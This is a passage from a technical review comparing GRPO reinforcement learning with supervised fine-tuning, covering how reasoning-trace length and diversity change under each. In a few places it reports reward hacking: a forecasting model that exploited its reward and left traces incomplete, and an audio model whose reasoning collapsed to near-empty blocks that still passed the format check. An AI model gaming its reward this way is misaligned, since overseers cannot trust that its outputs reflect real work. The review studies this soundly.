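To test the effect of fresher samples, Chaudhry ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated questions in three rounds, drawing each round's samples from the latest model. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, closing about 30 percent of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The share of traces truncated on the main test fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent, so fresher samples alone did not lengthen the traces.

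The 30 percent figure is rough because the three-round version also made more updates and used more answers, and because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The other 70 percent combines the effects of all the other differences: the wrong answers, the relative scoring, 300 refreshes instead of three, more samples and a learning rate five times as high.

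### Is GRPO a form of filtered SFT?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to repeated SFT on filtered samples. Reinforcement learning normally involves a series of decisions with consequences that unfold over time. In RLVR, however, the "state" after each token is just the text so far, and the reward comes only at the end and applies equally to every token. Writing an answer is therefore equivalent to making a single choice from a very large set of possible answers.

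If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the GRPO update, ignoring the drift penalty and clipping, raises the log-probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative SFT. Their version replaces the group-relative advantages with fixed weights of +0.5 and −0.5, and skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

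The algebra is sound, but the name stretches the term SFT, which ordinarily involves no negative examples. Whether ordinary SFT can match GRPO depends on how well a model does when trained only on its own correct answers. The table gives test accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with basic arithmetic.

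| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct and wrong answers, fixed weights | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

The version that uses both right and wrong answers scores close to GRPO in three of the four columns, which suggests the exact weights matter little. Leaving out the wrong answers lowers the Countdown score by 18 points with the larger model but raises it by 6 with the smaller one. Learning only from wrong answers works on GSM8K but fails completely on Countdown.

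Samineni and colleagues also tracked response length on Countdown with the 1.5B model. When the model trained only on correct answers, length stayed roughly constant. Under GRPO and the fixed-weight version, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers shortened at first and then became much longer. Question difficulty could account for some of this growth, because accuracy was rising and the questions the model still got wrong late in training were probably the hard ones. But accuracy also rose in the run that used only correct answers, and wrong answers did not lengthen in that run.

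The researchers blame the even spread of credit over tokens combined with the division by length. A short calculation supports the second part. Let r be the reward, T the answer's length and b the amount subtracted from every reward, which is 0.5 in the fixed-weight version. Averaged over fresh samples, the updates raise these quantities:

correct answers only: E[r/T]

correct and wrong answers: E[(r − b)/T] = E[r/T] − b × E[1/T]

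The extra term, −b × E[1/T], becomes less negative as answers get longer, whether or not they are correct. Including wrong answers in training therefore adds a pressure toward longer answers that is absent when training only on correct ones. Without the division by length, the extra term is the constant −b, so both kinds of training have the same average update.

That equality can easily fail in practice because it assumes an unlimited number of answers from the current model, whereas real runs use a handful per question, often from a slightly older version. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three 7B and 8B models on correct answers alone, on wrong answers alone, and on both. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on correct answers alone made responses steadily shorter, and training on wrong answers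 alone made them longer. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B.

Tang and colleagues also trained on both correct and wrong answers, multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Responses got shorter when correct answers had more weight and longer when wrong answers did. The ratio of the weights mattered much more than their size, and validation accuracy was highest when wrong answers had twice the weight of correct ones. When trained only on wrong answers, Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled characters. When trained only on correct ones, it learned to guess without reasoning, so short responses after training on a model's own correct answers are not always a sign of efficient reasoning.

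### A much smaller gap with more questions

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model on its own correct answers worked almost as well as GRPO. They used RAFT, which samples four answers to each of 1,024 questions, trains on the correct ones, and repeats with the updated model. A variant, RAFT++, also corrects for samples drawn from a slightly older version of the model and clips large updates as GRPO does. On three mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.3 percent with RAFT, 56.1 with RAFT++ and 56.3 with GRPO. A 3B Llama model scored 25.9, 27.6 and 28.4 percent with the same three methods.

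The contrast with Chaudhry's 10.9 points is probably due to the supply of examples. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 questions and kept sampling new answers, while Chaudhry's single-round SFT trained four or eight times on the same answers to at most 100 questions. Clipping and the correction for stale samples, which Chaudhry's SFT lacked, also added almost 4 points to the Qwen model's score. Chaudhry acknowledges that the result applies to one recipe and does not rule out a better form of filtered fine-tuning.

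RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had dropped quickly. The researchers conclude that training on wrong answers helps keep the model exploring. When they loosened the clipping rule to preserve variety, RAFT++ did better late in training without using any wrong answers, so penalizing wrong answers is not the only way to keep the model exploring.

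Xiong and colleagues also claim that GRPO's main strength is discarding questions on which every answer is wrong. They compared GRPO with Reinforce, a simpler algorithm that gives correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1 without subtracting a group mean. When every answer to a question is wrong, Reinforce penalizes them all, and removing such questions brought the largest improvement. This explains why GRPO beats Reinforce, but it can't explain an advantage over RAFT, which never trains on those answers either.

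### Selecting for short answers

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* uses the link between GRPO and SFT to shorten traces. The researchers removed GRPO's drift penalty, division by the standard deviation and subtraction of the group mean, and gave a reward of 1 only to correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens. All other answers get a weight of zero, so the method reduces to SFT on the model's own short, correct answers, with the model generating new samples throughout training.

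| | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune (reinforcement learning) | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

On average across five mathematics tests, on-policy SFT made traces nearly 80 percent shorter in the smaller model and 70 percent shorter in the larger, with almost no loss of accuracy. ThinkPrune also rewards only correct answers within a length limit, but it keeps the group-relative scoring, and its traces stayed longer. The researchers suggest that this is because ThinkPrune penalizes good answers that slightly exceed the limit, whereas on-policy SFT leaves them out.

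Most of the shortening surely comes from the length limit. The smaller model originally averaged 17,418 tokens on AIME 2024, so a 3,500-token filter keeps only unusually short correct answers. Both models had also learned to write at length from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which left plenty to cut. Samineni and colleagues trained on correct answers without selecting for brevity, and their length cap was generous for such simple puzzles. They saw no comparable drop.

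The results depended heavily on how recently the model had generated its training examples. For comparison, the researchers had the 7B model generate all the examples for 50 training steps at once, trained it on them, and repeated this seven times. The questions, filter and loss were the same, but traces shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. One possible reason is that short correct traces are rare at first and become more common as the model changes, so a batch generated in advance soon lags behind what the model could learn from next.

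The researchers also tried dividing each answer's loss by its own length. Length and accuracy both collapsed to nearly zero after about 250 steps. The calculation above predicts the direction of this failure. In GRPO, the same division lengthens wrong answers, but training only on correct answers involves no negative weights, so the division just pushes the model toward short correct answers. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch kept training stable.

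### The questions each method learns from

GRPO gives hard questions more influence than rejection-sampling fine-tuning does, even when the questions and samples are identical. Suppose the model solves an easy question in seven of eight attempts, using 400 tokens each time, and a hard one in one of eight, using 1,600 tokens. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps all eight correct answers, which average 550 tokens. In GRPO, each easy success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the hard success gets +2.65, so the two questions receive the same total credit. Weighted by credit, the correct answers average 1,000 tokens. GRPO would therefore put more weight on longer solutions even if wrong answers contributed nothing to the update.

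The imbalance is worse on even harder questions. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that a very difficult question may need many samples before one is correct. GRPO also gets no signal from such a question until a group contains a correct answer, and it gets none from questions the model always solves. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed questions, the share of groups with no signal rose from 26–29 percent early in training to 61–70 percent at the end.

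*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which also uses Countdown, reports that dividing advantages by the standard deviation gave longer responses and lower final performance. The division gives questions solved once or seven times out of eight more influence relative to questions solved about half the time, which could lengthen responses if the hard questions need long solutions. It does not cause the balance in the example, since questions solved once and questions solved seven times get equal credit with or without it.

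Selection can also distort measurements of response length during training. In *NGRPO* (2025), a study of a GRPO variant, two methods that dropped groups with only correct answers produced longer responses in training because the remaining questions were harder. But one of those methods, DAPO, produced steadily shorter responses on a fixed set of test questions.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this hidden selection explains why reinforcement learning often does better than SFT on unfamiliar data. They had vision-language models answer each training question eight times and called the question easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong, and medium otherwise. SFT on the hard questions alone lowered a 7B model's accuracy on artistic versions of familiar objects by 14 points, while SFT on the medium ones raised it slightly.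 SFT on the full set minus the hard questions averaged 62.1 percent on four unfamiliar test sets, compared with 59.5 percent for GRPO and 57.6 percent for ordinary SFT.

Chaudhry had predicted that a similar filter would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but SFT on the curated questions scored 2.7 points lower than SFT on the full mixed set. This is probably because the two filters removed different things. Lu and colleagues supplied the correct label for every image, including those the model could not classify, so their filter removed examples far from the model's own behavior. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, questions the model never solves already contribute no examples. Chaudhry's filter cut the training set from 7,961 answers to 6,653, and most of the lost answers must have come from the seven easy questions it removed, which had up to 192 correct answers each.

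The image tasks involved labels and locations, so they are weak evidence about reasoning traces. In a separate experiment on school science and mathematics, Lu and colleagues trained each model on its own correct reasoning. The results were almost the same as with GRPO. The 3B model scored 47.6 percent, compared with 48.1 percent under GRPO, and the 7B model scored 53.2 percent, compared with 53.1 percent. SFT on a larger model's solutions to medium-difficulty questions beat both methods, with scores of 50.1 percent for the 3B model and 55.3 percent for the 7B model.

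### Data from a model's trained descendant

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, collected correct answers from the trained version, and used them for SFT on the original model. With one answer per question, this SFT matched GRPO in mathematics. On other reasoning tasks, it did better than SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, but worse than GRPO.

Some of that remaining gap may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7 percent, the model fine-tuned on the relative's answers scored 19.4 percent, and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so the last model must often have failed to give an answer the checker could read. GRPO may have preserved the model's ability to answer in the expected format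 better than SFT did.

A mixture of 70 percent the relative's answers and 30 percent Qwen3-14B's did better than either source alone. When the researchers also matched GRPO's total number of rollouts, a 90/10 mixture outperformed GRPO on the general tasks. They attribute the benefit of more answers to rare solution methods, which may appear too few times in a small dataset for a model to learn them. These results cast doubt on the idea that GRPO's objective gives a general advantage in accuracy, although producing the best SFT data required running GRPO first.

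### What the objective adds

When SFT uses the model's own correct answers instead of a teacher's, there is little evidence that GRPO gives shorter traces than SFT. Chaudhry's GRPO models wrote longer traces than the SFT models, and in the experiments by Samineni and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, the increase in length came from wrong answers. The one large reduction was in on-policy SFT, which used a supervised objective with a strict length filter. In the comparisons where GRPO models wrote shorter traces than teacher-trained models, the difference is therefore probably due more to the teachers than to GRPO's objective.

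The effect on accuracy depends on how well the supervised method uses its samples. Penalizing failures seems to help most when there are few questions or the model's answers are quickly becoming less varied, and seems almost unnecessary when correct answers are plentiful and freshly sampled. No experiment here measures trace length while separately varying the use of wrong answers, the relative scoring and the freshness of the samples. A version of Chaudhry's experiment that resampled at every step, weighted questions equally and still discarded wrong answers would nearly isolate the effect of learning from failure. None of these studies measured grounding, so they don't test the second half of the claim.

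## How length moves during reinforcement learning runs

Most evidence on length under reinforcement learning comes from runs with no SFT arm. These runs can show whether traces grew or shrank from a given starting point, and comparing runs under different settings can show which settings matter, but they cannot show an advantage over SFT. For example, if GRPO shortens a model's traces from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, SFT on 3,000-token examples might well have shortened them further.

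### Growth from a short start

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, more than any other model, led people to see longer answers as a sign of reasoning. In 2025 DeepSeek published a curve showing the model's average answer growing from hundreds of tokens to many thousands as its accuracy rose. The company described this as the model learning by itself to think for longer, and called one passage where the model stopped to re-examine its work an "aha moment". The model had no SFT stage, so the growth could not have come from fine-tuning on a teacher's traces.

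The token cap also affected answer length. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, and both length and accuracy jumped when the cap rose. Presumably, long attempts that the old cap would have cut off could now finish and earn a reward.

Later work made the growth look less remarkable. Liu, Chen and colleagues found self-reflection in the base model and saw wrong answers lengthen as much as correct ones, while Fatemi and colleagues shortened other models' traces with little loss of accuracy. The curve is still good evidence that traces can grow a great deal when a capable model starts with short answers, has a generous length limit and is trained on problems where extra reasoning helps.

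Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, offer a general argument for growth, based on information theory. Let X be the question, Y the final answer and Zₜ the first t tokens of the response. Then

H(Y | X, Zₜ) − H(Y | X, Zₜ₊₁) = I(Y; token t+1 | X, Zₜ) ≥ 0

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the next token carries about the answer. The researchers infer that a model can become more certain of its answer by writing more, even if the extra tokens are empty. The identity is correct, but it provides only a weak incentive to write more. A token that carries no information about the answer does not reduce the uncertainty, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer, which receives no reward.

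Their stronger argument is that developers often discard easy questions because groups with only correct answers give GRPO no signal. The remaining questions tend to need long solutions, so most of the rewarded answers are long.

### Growth on questions already solved

Traces can also grow on questions that give no training signal. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which every answer in the group was correct at the start of training. The advantages on these questions were all zero, so their rewards could not directly change the answers under GRPO. The answers still became longer, on both training and test questions. SFT from the same base model also lengthened them.

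The cause must lie in training on other questions, since the same parameters produce all the answers. Wu and colleagues counted words such as "however" and "wait" during the reinforcement-learning run. As answers grew longer, the counts rose on questions the model always solved, and rose more on questions it solved less than 60 percent of the time. They conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard questions, where this helps, and then does the same on easy ones. The counts alone can't establish this, because longer answers have more room for such words, but Chaudhry's comparison of easy and mixed training questions also supports it.

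This is the only result in this section that compares SFT with reinforcement learning, and it does not show that either method leaves response length unchanged on easy questions. It is a poor basis for ranking the two methods because SFT stood in for an earlier stage of training, and its effect would depend on the length of the training examples.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to cut off unusually long answers in groups where every answer is correct. The cutoff is the group's mean length plus three standard deviations. Suppose 31 of 32 correct answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 4,000. The mean is 1,094 and the standard deviation 522, so the cutoff is about 2,660 tokens. The long answer is cut off there and marked wrong, which gives it an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others +0.18. Without the cutoff, every answer would have had an advantage of zero, so the group would not have affected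 training. With it, the group pushes the model toward shorter answers. The rule needs large groups, because in a group as small as eight no answer can lie three standard deviations above the mean.

### Shrinkage from a long start

The outlier rule affected fewer than 0.5 percent of answers, and most of the shortening had other causes. Wu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to write long traces through SFT. With the rule switched off and the rest of the recipe unchanged, the model's average length on AIME 2024 still fell from 15,498 tokens to 6,879. Turning the rule on reduced the average by another 1,728 tokens.

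In the run without the rule, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 51.5 percent. Wrong answers are longer than correct ones, so this gain alone would shorten the average answer. Given the lengths that Fatemi and colleagues measured for this model's correct and wrong answers on the same test, the gain would account for about 1,460 of the 8,600 tokens by which the average fell.

The token cap is a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues trained with caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, then tested on AIME 2024 with a cap of 32,768. Both versions in the table below include the outlier rule.

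| Model | Before training | 4,000-token cap | 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 43.1%, 3,342 tokens | 52.2%, 5,151 tokens |
| 7B | 55.1%, 13,088 tokens | 54.8%, 2,958 tokens | 62.6%, 4,903 tokens |
| 32B | 72.4%, 10,299 tokens | 65.3%, 2,622 tokens | 73.2%, 4,151 tokens |

The models could have written more during the test but had learned to stop early. The tighter cap always produced shorter traces and lower accuracy than the looser one, and it lowered the 32B model's accuracy by seven points compared with no training at all.

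Bounhar and colleagues attribute a similar reduction to easy questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that writes long traces, on mathematics problems with an unusually large share of moderately easy ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no length penalty. A second, shorter stage moved gradually to harder problems. Both stages had a cap of 16,384 tokens, while the tests below allowed about 42,000.

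| Test | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 → 70.0% | 21,090 → 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 4.6 → 47.4% | 29,642 → 11,612 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 → 95.2% | 5,466 → 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 89.1 → 89.0% | 1,792 → 1,893 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.2 → 70.2% | 8,882 → 6,290 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6 → 39.5% | 2,074 → 1,950 |
| Average | 61.7 → 68.6% | 11,491 → 5,712 |

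The average trace length halved. The drop on AIME 2025 amounts to one question out of 30, so accuracy was essentially unchanged on that test. The rise in average accuracy is less convincing because it comes entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard, and the average over the other five tests fell from 73.1 to 72.8 percent. The starting model's 4.6 percent on Omni-MATH-Hard also looks too low to reflect its ability, since SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, scored 35.3 percent. Many of the starting model's answers may have reached the length limit before finishing.

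During the first stage, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 33 to 70 percent under the 16,384-token limit. Before this stage, the model already scored 73.3 percent when it had 42,000 tokens, so it was mostly learning to finish within the shorter limit rather than learning more mathematics.

The experiment had no control run with the same cap but without the easy problems, so it can't separate the effects of the two, which may well work together. Bounhar and colleagues argue that easy problems dominate training because they earn most of the reward. Under GRPO's relative scoring, however, a problem solved in 15 of 16 attempts carries the same total credit as one solved once in 16. The easy problem adds a heavy penalty on its single failure, which gets an advantage of −3.87, against +0.26 for each success. If that failure was an answer that hit the cap, the penalty falls on excessive length.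 On a hard problem, many failures would be wrong at any length, so penalizing them teaches the model less about when to stop.

The cap also made some problems look harder than they were. Bounhar and colleagues retested the starting model on 256 problems it had never solved within the cap, this time allowing 42,000 tokens for each, and it solved some of them.

### Two models shorter, two longer

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) found in *Seeing Isn't Enough* that the same training recipe could make responses longer or shorter. They converted written mathematics problems into images and kept those that a vision-language model solved as text but not as images. They then trained four models on these images with GRPO. The table gives results on 500 competition problems shown as images.

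| Model | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 → 82.4% | 985 → 889 | −10% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 37.3 → 49.9% | 690 → 655 | −5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 → 64.8% | 579 → 633 | +9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 → 58.8% | 519 → 577 | +11% |

All four models became more accurate. The two that started with the longest answers shortened them, and the other two lengthened theirs. Lau and colleagues conclude that the gains are unlikely to come from wordiness alone. Starting length could explain the difference in direction. Training also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which would have affected Qwen3-VL-8B most.

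The training prompt is another possible explanation. Lau and colleagues told the two Qwen2.5 models to enclose their reasoning in special tags and gave them a small reward for doing so. The other two models do not produce those tags, so their prompt and reward required only a boxed final answer. The two models whose outputs grew longer were thus also the two rewarded for writing a separate block of reasoning. Each model also had its own set of 1,586 to 4,043 training problems, because Lau and colleagues selected problems based on that model's failures.

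The study also trained all four models with SFT on the same selected problems, using each model's own correct solutions to the text versions. For every model, average accuracy was lower with SFT than with GRPO. The length analysis covers only the starting models and the GRPO models, although the SFT models would have made a good matched comparison.

### Collapse

Growth and moderate shrinkage both depend on the trace helping the model earn its reward. When it doesn't help, the trace can nearly disappear. This happened under ordinary GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, where a model answers questions about speech, music and other sounds. The paper notes that some of these questions require only accurate hearing. The reward covered the final answer and the required format, and a nearly empty reasoning block passes the format check.

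Accuracy improved even though the model had largely stopped reasoning in writing. Ordinary GRPO raised its score from 65.2 to 75.2 percent on one audio test and from 56.7 to 62.2 percent on another. Someone who saw only accuracy and length might mistake this for very efficient reasoning.

The researchers then rewarded the trace itself. Given the recording, a second model wrote criteria for good reasoning and checked each trace against them. Longer traces can satisfy more criteria, so this reward encouraged length, and the researchers balanced it with a penalty proportional to length. With both terms, length stabilized and accuracy on the first test reached 78.0 percent, compared with 77.2 percent without the length penalty.

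Even a small length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and equally good, but four have 100 tokens and four have 200. Only the penalty then makes their rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether the penalty has a weight of 0.15 or 0.0015. In the audio study, the answers usually differed in their scores on the criteria too, which would have weakened the effect.

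A milder failure occurred in Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning (DAPO) directly, the model repeatedly exploited the reward and left its reasoning traces incomplete. They fixed this by first using SFT on a small set of reasoning traces, most of them generated by GPT-5.

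With only two possible answers, a model that guesses is right half the time. Eight guesses are all correct or all wrong in only 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.8 percent of groups, so nearly every group produces nonzero advantages, but these are unrelated to the quality of the traces. Written reasoning also seems unnecessary for this task, since a model trained by SFT to output only the label was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.35 percent for the version that reasoned first. Here SFT on a teacher's traces taught the model to write coherent traces, which reinforcement learning alone had not done.

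### What decides the direction

The ratio of starting length to the token cap predicts surprisingly well whether length rises or falls during a run. The table sorts the runs above, along with three from earlier sections, by that ratio.

| Run | Tokens before | Cap in training | Ratio | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B, no outlier rule, AMC problems | 10,316 | about 8,000 | 1.3 | −53% |
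| Sun, wireless mathematics | 907 | 768 | 1.2 | −26% |
| Kou and colleagues, after SFT with "wait" | 2,466 | 3,072 | 0.8 | −69% |
| Bounhar and colleagues, average of six tests | 11,491 | 16,384 | 0.7 | −50% |
| Lau and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 985 | 2,048 | 0.5 | −10% |
| Quantum field theory | 7,148 | 20,000 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Lau and colleagues, InternVL3.5-1B | 690 | 2,048 | 0.3 | −5% |
| Lau and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 579 | 2,048 | 0.3 | +9% |
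| Lau and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 519 | 2,048 | 0.3 | +11% |

Models whose answers started at an average of more than about half the length cap came to give much shorter answers. In models that started far below the cap, answers stayed about the same length or got longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Chaudhry's models also started far below their caps, and their answers got longer. This makes sense because a cap close to the average length cuts off many answers and penalizes them.

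The table is only a rough guide because most of the lengths come from test questions, which may be harder than the training questions, and the runs differ in many other ways. A model that starts with long outputs probably also has more repetition to lose, so some of these traces might have shrunk under any cap. Training one model under several caps, including one it never reaches, would separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the initial repetition. Wu and colleagues tested only two caps, both well below the starting length on AIME 2024.

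The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model needs to reason. The audio model's traces collapsed because the reward did not depend on them. When reasoning helps, harder questions tend to lengthen traces, as they did in Chaudhry's runs. Reward terms for format, detail or brevity can also lengthen or shorten traces, whatever the cap.

### Curves that mislead

Accuracy can rise during a run for reasons other than better reasoning, which makes the accompanying length curve hard to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had no connection to correctness. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from the same training. The paper attributes Qwen's gain to training that amplified the model's existing habits, particularly reasoning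 by writing code, which became much more common.

Code and prose differ in length, so a shift from one to the other would change the average response length even without a reward for length or accuracy. A control run with random rewards, like Chaudhry's, can reveal this effect.

Contamination, meaning test questions in a model's training data, is another problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the rest exactly for more than half of the questions, but for none of those in a newer test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved performance.

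A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need a reasoning trace to find it. Training could then shorten the trace without reducing accuracy, which would look like efficient reasoning. This risk extends to newer tests such as AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025. In August 2025, Qwen released the model that Bounhar and colleagues used, so its training data could have included the questions. Problems written after a model's release are a safer test of whether shorter traces preserve accuracy.

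### Deployed systems

The length of a commercial model's traces is even weaker evidence of how its developer trained it. Many current models let the user choose the reasoning effort, so the same parameters can produce short or long traces. Bounhar and colleagues screened training problems using existing labels from GPT-5 mini at its "minimal" setting, whereas Mule and colleagues had GPT-5 write example traces at its "high" setting. Developers also combine SFT and reinforcement learning, often without publishing the examples, token caps or length penalties, and some show users a summary instead of the full trace.

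Effort settings can affect research comparisons too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, one of the teachers in the quantum field theory study, has low, medium and high effort settings. A different setting could have given the student much longer or shorter examples to copy, even with the same teacher, questions and training method.

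## Changes in the structure of the reasoning

Reasoning traces of the same length can differ greatly in structure. In one 3,000-token trace, a model might follow a single calculation to its end, while in another it might try four methods and abandon three. To compare structure after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, researchers have counted the different solutions a model writes, mapped recurring steps, tracked particular phrases, and tested whether other models can follow the text.

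### Counting different solutions

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a model: the base model, one after reinforcement learning, one after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and one after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They used published models of three sizes and sampled 256 answers to each problem from three mathematics competitions. The 7B models also wrote 128 answers to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

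The researchers separated correct answers from wrong ones and scored every pair within each group with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale of 0 to 100. A clustering algorithm then merged similar answers until no two clusters had an average similarity of 60 or more (70 for the programming tasks). Each remaining cluster counts as one path. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong paths per problem.

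| Model and test | Before (correct / wrong) | After SFT | After RL | After SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 4.4 / 88.2 | 22.2 / 82.2 | 3.3 / 46.1 | 22.5 / 22.6 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 7.0 / 16.5 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 15.1 / 52.3 | 26.4 / 36.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 | 16.8 / 7.6 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 7.3 / 82.5 | 39.1 / 38.8 | 3.3 / 27.2 | 25.6 / 14.6 |
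| 7B, AIME 2025 | 3.6 / 92.0 | 16.3 / 46.8 | 1.1 / 15.8 | 14.1 / 25.5 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 19.9 / 53.4 | 23.8 / 11.6 | 3.4 / 4.7 | 16.6 / 7.3 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 23.6 / 54.4 | 48.9 / 8.4 | 5.8 / 4.6 | 26.6 / 3.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 7.5 / 157.5 | 38.5 / 26.8 | 1.9 / 23.4 | 31.0 / 17.8 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 6.7 / 151.2 | 21.2 / 33.0 | 1.0 / 17.5 | 23.0 / 32.9 |
| 14B, AMC 2023 | 32.8 / 98.2 | 24.1 / 7.7 | 3.6 / 6.8 | 26.2 / 7.4 |

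In every row of the table, reinforcement learning on a base model reduced the number of wrong reasoning paths, by 48 to 93 percent, and correct ones, by 25 to 89 percent. SFT increased the number of correct paths in every row but the last. The paper's conclusion that SFT preserves wrong paths fits only the smallest model, and mainly on AIME 2024. In the 14B model, SFT cut wrong paths on that test from 157.5 to 26.8.

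The growth in correct paths after SFT partly reflects higher accuracy, because a set of correct answers can't contain more paths than answers. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time gives about 13 correct answers in 256 attempts, so it can show at most about 13 correct paths. At 50 percent, the limit rises to about 128. The fall after reinforcement learning is more striking, since those models generally gave more correct answers but used fewer paths. Comparing the same number of correct answers from each model would be fairer.

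The size of the effect also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, SFT multiplied the number of correct paths by 5.4 at a threshold of 60, but only 1.7 at a threshold of 50. With BLEU, which compares whole words, SFT multiplied the number of correct paths by ten and left the number of wrong paths unchanged. Reinforcement learning on the base model reduced the numbers of both correct and wrong paths in all three settings.

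Differences in length can also be mistaken for differences in method. If one trace contains all of another and is three times as long, chrF is 71 in one direction and 38 in the other. The average of 55 is below the threshold, so the two traces would count as separate paths even if the extra text were only repeated checking.

This is also not a matched comparison. Matsutani and colleagues say they did not control for differences in training data. The 1.5B and 7B base and reinforcement-learning models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the SFT models. However, when the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B base model themselves on a smaller dataset with one DeepSeek-R1-style answer per question, the directions of change were the same.

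### One attempt or many

Concentrating on fewer reasoning paths can make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it over many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, which are solved by different methods. Before training, the model finds the right method on 30 percent of its attempts at A and 10 percent of its attempts at B. Reinforcement learning then makes it favor A's method so strongly that it solves A on 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

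For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaged over the two problems, this gives:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% |
| 32 | 98% | 50% |

Matsutani and colleagues use the loss of correct paths to explain an earlier finding that base models overtake their reinforcement-learning versions when both get enough attempts. But pass@k on a single problem depends only on p, the probability that one attempt is correct, so losing nine of ten correct methods does not lower pass@k if the model uses the tenth often enough to keep p from falling. Pass@k falls on problems where the model's favoured method fails and it has lost the rare method that worked.

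### Mapping the steps

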